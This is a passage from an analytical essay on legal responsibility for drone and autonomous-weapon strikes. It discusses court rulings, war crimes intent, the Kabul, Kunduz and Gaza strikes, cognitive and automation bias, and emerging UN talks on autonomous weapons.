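On 15 July 2025, six days after the Ukraine judgment, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by two Yemenis who had lost relatives in an American drone strike on the village of Khashamir in 2012. Signals between drones over Yemen and their crews in the United States pass through a relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in western Germany. The complainants wanted the German government to do more to ensure that the base was used lawfully. An appeal court in Münster had partly agreed with them in 2019, but a higher court reversed its decision in 2020.

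The constitutional judges rejected the complaint, though they accepted that Germany can have a duty under its own constitution to protect foreigners abroad from another state. The duty arises only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating the international law that protects life. The judges left open whether the relay station was a sufficient connection. They found no serious danger of systematic violations because they considered the American view of who counts as a legitimate target defensible.

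This ruling neither supports nor undermines Rosén's claim, which is about a state that watches and strikes, and so controls the people below. Germany did neither in Yemen, and the judges did not ask whether it controlled anyone there. The duty they described arises from what a state allows on its own territory. That duty may be more useful than Rosén's argument to victims of American strikes, because they could bring a case in a European court without proving that anyone controlled them, but the Yemeni complainants still lost.

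### Is the power to kill enough?

Some later writers drop Frau's requirement of time and argue that the ability to kill a person is enough for jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar view in 2018 of a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It concluded that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whom its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The United States is a party to that treaty but does not accept that the treaty applies to its conduct abroad.

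English judges have disagreed about the same idea in litigation over Iraq. In 2015 George Leggatt, then a High Court judge, held that killing someone is the most complete form of physical control, and that no principled line separated the shootings in Basra from other killings by state agents. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2016, reading *Al-Skeini* as requiring the state to have some control over the person before it uses lethal force.

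The objection behind that reading is that watching and striking people differs from governing or detaining them. A detainee depends on the state for food, safety and release, while a man under a drone does not know it is there and can go where he likes. Frau concedes this when he concludes that following someone with a drone for days does not deprive them of their right to liberty. The reply is that the man is free only as long as the crew allows, and that he is as much in the state's power as a prisoner with respect to the right to life, the only right at stake in a strike.

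The reply is persuasive when the crew has been following a particular man. Before a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, an Islamic State member from Cardiff, near Raqqa in August 2015, the British government had identified him, decided to kill him and waited for an opportunity. That is a good deal of control before the use of lethal force, and it is hard to see why it should count for less than a soldier's chance encounter with someone at a checkpoint. The reply is less persuasive for artillery fire at a map reference, where the gunners know nothing about the people they hit. Rosén's emphasis on surveillance could therefore give the power-to-kill theory the limit it lacks, by making jurisdiction depend on how far the state had singled a person out.

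Under that limit, the person with the strongest claim to have been under the state's control is usually the suspected fighter, because that is whom the crew singles out. A child in the next room, whom nobody was following and perhaps nobody had seen, has a weaker claim to have been under its control, despite having a stronger moral claim. If jurisdiction depends on what the crew saw, a crew that looks less carefully brings fewer people under the Convention's protection. To avoid rewarding carelessness, a court would have to include the people the crew could have seen as well as those it did see.

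## Who answers when a drone strike goes wrong

When a court finds a breach of human rights law or of the duty to verify targets, it usually holds a state responsible. Bereaved families often also want to know which people were at fault. Rosén does not discuss individual guilt or command responsibility in his summaries, so any conclusion about individuals has to be inferred from his argument.

Better surveillance makes it harder to plead ignorance after a strike, but this helps more in holding a state responsible than in convicting an individual of a war crime. If a drone has filmed a house all day, the commander who then shells it can hardly claim that nobody could have known about the family inside, and investigators can check his account against the recording. A state's duty of precaution depends on what its forces could practicably have found out, whereas a war crimes prosecutor usually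 has to prove what the accused actually believed.

### What a prosecutor must prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". Marchant explains in *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz* that the accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Two relevant war crimes are intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The Statute makes the second a crime only in wars between states, but German law also covers civil wars. An honest mistake about who is in a building defeats both charges, even if the mistake was careless.

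Some courts have accepted less than this. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor reviewed a NATO attack on a convoy near Djakovica, Kosovo, in April 1999. The pilots had mistaken a mix of military and civilian vehicles for a military column. According to Marchant, the committee thought that the pilots might have benefited from more information, but that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to justify charges.

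Command responsibility has a lower threshold, because it can rest on what a superior should have known. Better surveillance ought to matter here, since an officer who can replay the video of every strike will struggle to claim that he missed a pattern of unlawful killing. But "should have known" refers to subordinates' crimes, not to the presence of a family in a house they hit by mistake.

Suppose a drone crew follows a suspected bomb-maker to a farmhouse. An image analyst at another base watches the video and reports two adults inside. A colonel orders the strike, and the crew's operator fires. The strike kills the man, who turns out to have been a farmer, along with his wife and two children.

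The operator fired at a target that others had confirmed, so he did not intend to attack civilians. If he had seen the children run in, he would have had to speak up or hold fire, because the duty to call off an attack covers anyone able to do so. The analyst made a mistake and might lose her job. She could be prosecuted if she had seen the children and left them out of her report so that the strike would go ahead. The colonel could have waited another hour, so he probably breached the duty of precaution, and his army can discipline him. But a court probably cannot convict him of a war crime, because he believed he was killing a bomb-maker.

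The state is responsible for all three of them, and the colonel's failure to wait is enough to put it in breach. If he had made every feasible check and still been wrong, many military lawyers would say there was no breach either, and the family could hope only for a voluntary payment.

### Eight hours over Kabul

The inference from Rosén also assumes that people understand what they see. Krebs examined military investigations into four attacks between 2009 and 2021, two Israeli and two American. All four killed civilians, and each time the military at least partly blamed faulty aerial images or a misreading of them. She compared the investigators' findings with psychological research on how people make decisions.

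The most recent case is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a bomb attack at the airport had killed many people. According to intelligence reports, the local branch of Islamic State would attack again, using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle. Drones spotted a white Corolla near a suspected Islamic State compound and followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who had worked for an aid organisation since 2006.

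Analysts described Ahmadi's driving as "evasive", took the water containers he loaded for explosives, and spotted a motorcycle nearby. When he parked in a courtyard and someone shut the gate, they thought he had reached the starting point for the attack. The strike killed ten civilians, including Ahmadi and seven children. One analyst noticed more movement from the house just before impact, but it was too late to react.

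The military first called this a "righteous strike". After a New York Times investigation, an Air Force inquiry accepted that all the dead were civilians but found no violation of law. It blamed "execution errors" and "confirmation bias", the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The Pentagon punished nobody. The public saw part of an earlier inquiry by US Central Command only in January 2023, when the newspaper obtained 66 partly redacted pages through a lawsuit.

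These forces watched for far longer than most commanders could, and the watching probably made things worse. Suppose an analyst treats each ambiguous stop as twice as likely to come from a bomber as from an aid worker. After five stops, the analyst's odds that the driver is a bomber are 32 times higher. But if an aid worker would make just as many stops, the odds should not have changed. More video helps only if analysts also look for signs that they are wrong.

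They had some chances to find such signs. After the strike had been approved, an intelligence report indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day, so the threat was no longer imminent. The team went ahead because it did not want to lose sight of the car. Krebs found no evidence in the released pages that anyone had checked the licence plate or tried to identify the driver.

### Firewood, children and a hospital gate

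Poor images caused more of the trouble in the Israeli cases. In January 2009 soldiers in Gaza gathered about a hundred members of the al-Samouni family in one house. The next morning some of the men went out for firewood. Officers looking at a grainy drone image mistook the wood for rocket-propelled grenades, and the shelling that followed killed 21 people. Ground troops knew who was in the house, but that information apparently did not affect the decision to shell.

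In July 2014, drone operators watching a Hamas compound by the beach in Gaza reported that several running figures were Hamas fighters. Israeli missiles killed four boys aged ten and eleven. The Israeli state later told its High Court that the forces could not have recognised them as children from the air, although photographs taken from the ground clearly showed that they were. Krebs asks why the military relied on a sensor that could not distinguish a child from an adult. This is the right question for a duty of precaution, but in the criminal inquiry the sensor's weakness helped the people who had relied on it.

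In the fourth case, a crewed gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people. The crew's infrared sensors did not show the colours of the flag marking the building. The crew had instructions to look for a large building with an arch-shaped gate, and settled on the hospital because its gate had a covered overhang. The military disciplined sixteen people and opened no criminal investigation.

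Krebs identifies several biases in these cases besides confirmation bias. People judge a threat more likely if they can easily recall a recent attack, and they adjust too little from a first guess. They also give video too much weight. Krebs cites a simulated emergency run by McGuirl, Sarter and Woods, in which nearly all the participants missed important changes that other sources reported but the video did not show.

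Her evidence has limits, most of which she acknowledges. She chose attacks that went wrong, so her cases cannot show how often drone video misleads people or prevents a mistake. She does not claim that armies would decide better without it. Investigators named confirmation bias only in the Kabul case, and she infers it in the others from the course of events. Her claim that the view from above dehumanises people is less convincing, because it rests partly on phrases that a soldier on the ground might also have used, such as an officer's remark that an area was "swarming with insurgents".

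Still, four cases are enough to show that people can see a target and be wrong about who it is, and this matters for guilt as well as for accuracy. The biases make people more certain than they should be. A person who is certain that he is attacking fighters does not intend to kill civilians, so the bias that causes the mistake can also give him a defence.

### The colonel at Kunduz

An earlier strike in the same Afghan city shows how this works in practice. On the evening of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The fighters brought in villagers to drain the fuel. According to the chronology in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), an American aircraft found the tankers at about 12.15 a.m. and sent live video to the base, where Colonel Georg Klein was in command.

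The aircraft ran low on fuel and left half an hour later. NATO headquarters would send another only if troops were in contact with the enemy, so Klein declared that they were, although they were not. Two F-15 fighters arrived, and their pilots proposed flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. At 1.49 a.m. the pilots dropped two 500-pound bombs on his order. Among the dead were Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight. Nobody has established the total number of deaths. Afghan investigators counted 30 civilians among 99 dead, while the UN mission counted 74 civilians.

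German prosecutors closed the criminal case in April 2010. Rešlová, in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, reproduces the part of the judgment that sets out their reasons. The offence required Klein to have expected civilian harm with certainty, and the prosecutors accepted that he had expected none. It was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and an informant had told the base at least seven times that only insurgents were present. The video matched the informant's account. Since Klein expected no civilian deaths, the prosecutors thought the question whether such deaths would be excessive "did not even arise". They also ruled out murder and every other ordinary offence, because they considered the strike lawful under international law.

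The live video therefore helped Klein. It showed people around two tankers, but the Taliban dressed like everyone else, and in the F-15s' infrared pictures nobody could tell who was carrying a weapon. If he had bombed the sandbank without any pictures, it would have been harder to accept that he believed everyone there was a fighter.

Marchant argues that Klein should have done more. Soon after the bombing, the F-15 crews spoke by radio to the crew of a much better equipped surveillance aircraft, who offered to help. Klein had never asked for such an aircraft, and Marchant thinks he had a duty at least to ask. This is very close to Rosén's view of precaution. Her case is somewhat weaker than she presents it, because she says Klein had seven hours after the tankers were located. By the Court's chronology, he had less than six hours from the informant's first call and about an hour and a half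 from the first video, which was still enough time to make a request. Marchant nevertheless finds that, on a straightforward reading of the law, he was not criminally liable.

Others judged Klein by different standards. NATO investigators thought one informant was not enough for such a complex target, according to a report leaked to Der Spiegel. A German parliamentary inquiry concluded that he should not have ordered the strike, but called his decision understandable. Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people without accepting liability. The European Court of Human Rights found Germany's investigation adequate. Klein later became a brigadier general, according to ECCHR, a Berlin human rights group that supported Hanan's case.

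### The responsibility gap

Critics who stress the distance between operator and target argue that remote warfare splits a killing among so many people that none of them feels responsible or can fairly be blamed. The cockpit transcript from Kunduz gives them some support, even though the aircraft had crews on board. One pilot told the other that "something doesn't feel right", but they reasoned that the controller at the base might have more information, and they dropped the bombs. Staff at the base were relying on an informant they could reach only through an interpreter.

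Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, make it harder to assign responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in 2007. He argued that nobody can be held responsible when a machine that learns and adapts does something that would be a war crime if a human soldier did it. Its programmers cannot foresee everything it will do, and they may have warned the army about this. The officer who sends it out cannot predict or control its choice of target, and the machine itself cannot deserve punishment.

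The legal requirement of intent strengthens this argument. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in one attack in 500. A commander releases it over a battlefield, and it destroys an ambulance. He knew such errors happen, but he did not know one would happen that day. If his human crews make the same mistake in one attack in 100, choosing the weapon over them was not reckless either.

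The usual reply is that people who deploy a weapon remain answerable for it. The commander chose where and when to use it, and could have kept it away from roads that ambulances use. He has the same duty of precaution as if he were firing a howitzer. If he released a weapon with a one-in-five error rate over a busy town, a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for conviction could convict him. In 2019, states taking part in UN talks on these weapons agreed that humans must retain responsibility and cannot transfer accountability to machines.

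Di Nucci (2016), in *Are drones out of control?*, rejects an earlier step in the argument, the belief that delegating important tasks to a machine reduces control overall. He thinks this belief rests on a flawed concept of control. A captain who uses an autopilot, for example, may be better able to take the ship where he wants. Everyday language can obscure this. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, an article on autonomous weapons, points out that people readily attribute human features to things such as cars and computers. Saying that a weapon "decides" to attack makes it easy to forget the person who switched it on.

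The reply works for reckless commanders and for states, but when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon and it goes wrong, nobody is guilty. The same is true when careful humans make the mistake. Nobody was punished for the Kabul strike, although people had made every decision. The gap comes more from what criminal law requires than from autonomy, though autonomous weapons would add more cases. One proposed remedy is law professor Rebecca Crootof's system of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious wrongs even if no individual had committed a crime.

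### When software flags the target

A human may still approve each strike but rely on software to find the targets. Such a system can log every image, the software's confidence in each identification, and the moment someone approved the attack. Investigators would have a much fuller record than they had for Kunduz. But suppose an operator approves eighty targets in an eight-hour shift, which leaves six minutes for each. If investigators later ask why he thought a particular van was carrying rockets, he may only be able to say that the software gave it a high score, and the software's designers may not be able to explain the score.

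Automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's output, adds to the danger. Krebs cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who says this bias can also lead people to assume that a target is not protected if no warning appears. In the attack on the Kunduz hospital, no warning could appear because the list of protected sites had not fully loaded before take-off.

Software that reports high confidence in a target can help an accused operator as the informant helped Klein, by making a false belief look honest and reasonable. The logs could also help a prosecutor, for example by showing that a commander knew his software misidentified most objects in bad weather and used it in a sandstorm anyway, which would be good evidence of recklessness. Much depends on whether the army keeps the logs and lets outsiders read them.

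### One soldier and a quadcopter in Gaza

Small armed drones bring the operator's view much closer to the target. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) examines the Israeli military's use of quadcopters in Gaza, some of which carry rifles. Brown University's Costs of War project published it in June. Mimi Syed is an emergency doctor who treated patients in Gaza, and Wes Bryant is the former Pentagon official who commented on the Minab school strike.

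Syed documented 18 children with gunshot wounds in August and September 2024, most of them with a single bullet in the head, neck, chest or abdomen. Witnesses who brought them to hospital blamed quadcopters in about 90% of the cases, and said that most of the children had been walking or playing away from any fighting. The paper analyses five cases in detail and identifies the bullets as a type that Israeli forces use but Hamas's usual rifles don't fire. The authors estimate that in three of the five, the bullet entered at between 30 and 60 degrees, too steep for most shots from the ground.

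This is serious evidence that quadcopters shot children, but weaker evidence about individual cases. The angle of a wound shows the bullet's direction relative to the body, so a child who was bending or lying down could have a steep wound from a level shot. The doctors depended on witnesses to identify the weapon, and 18 cases recorded in an overwhelmed hospital are not a representative sample. The wounds also cannot show what an operator saw on the screen. Israel denies deliberately targeting civilians, and it does not let foreign journalists or independent investigators into Gaza to check.

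If an operator did see a child clearly and fire one aimed shot, there would be little doubt about intent. Nobody could blame the death on a miscounted crowd or an unseen family, and responsibility would fall on one soldier instead of a long chain of people. But that soldier would be harder to find. Syed and colleagues explain that one soldier, or a team of two or three, can fly a quadcopter from a nearby rooftop, usually without a higher headquarters controlling the flight. Such a strike would have far fewer witnesses than a Reaper strike, where dozens of crew members and analysts see the video and any of them might object or later testify.

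On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's report that month, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed working towards a non-binding agreement over five years, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the rules cover only weapons that choose their own targets, they will not apply to a quadcopter that a soldier aims, or to strikes like those in Kabul and Kunduz.
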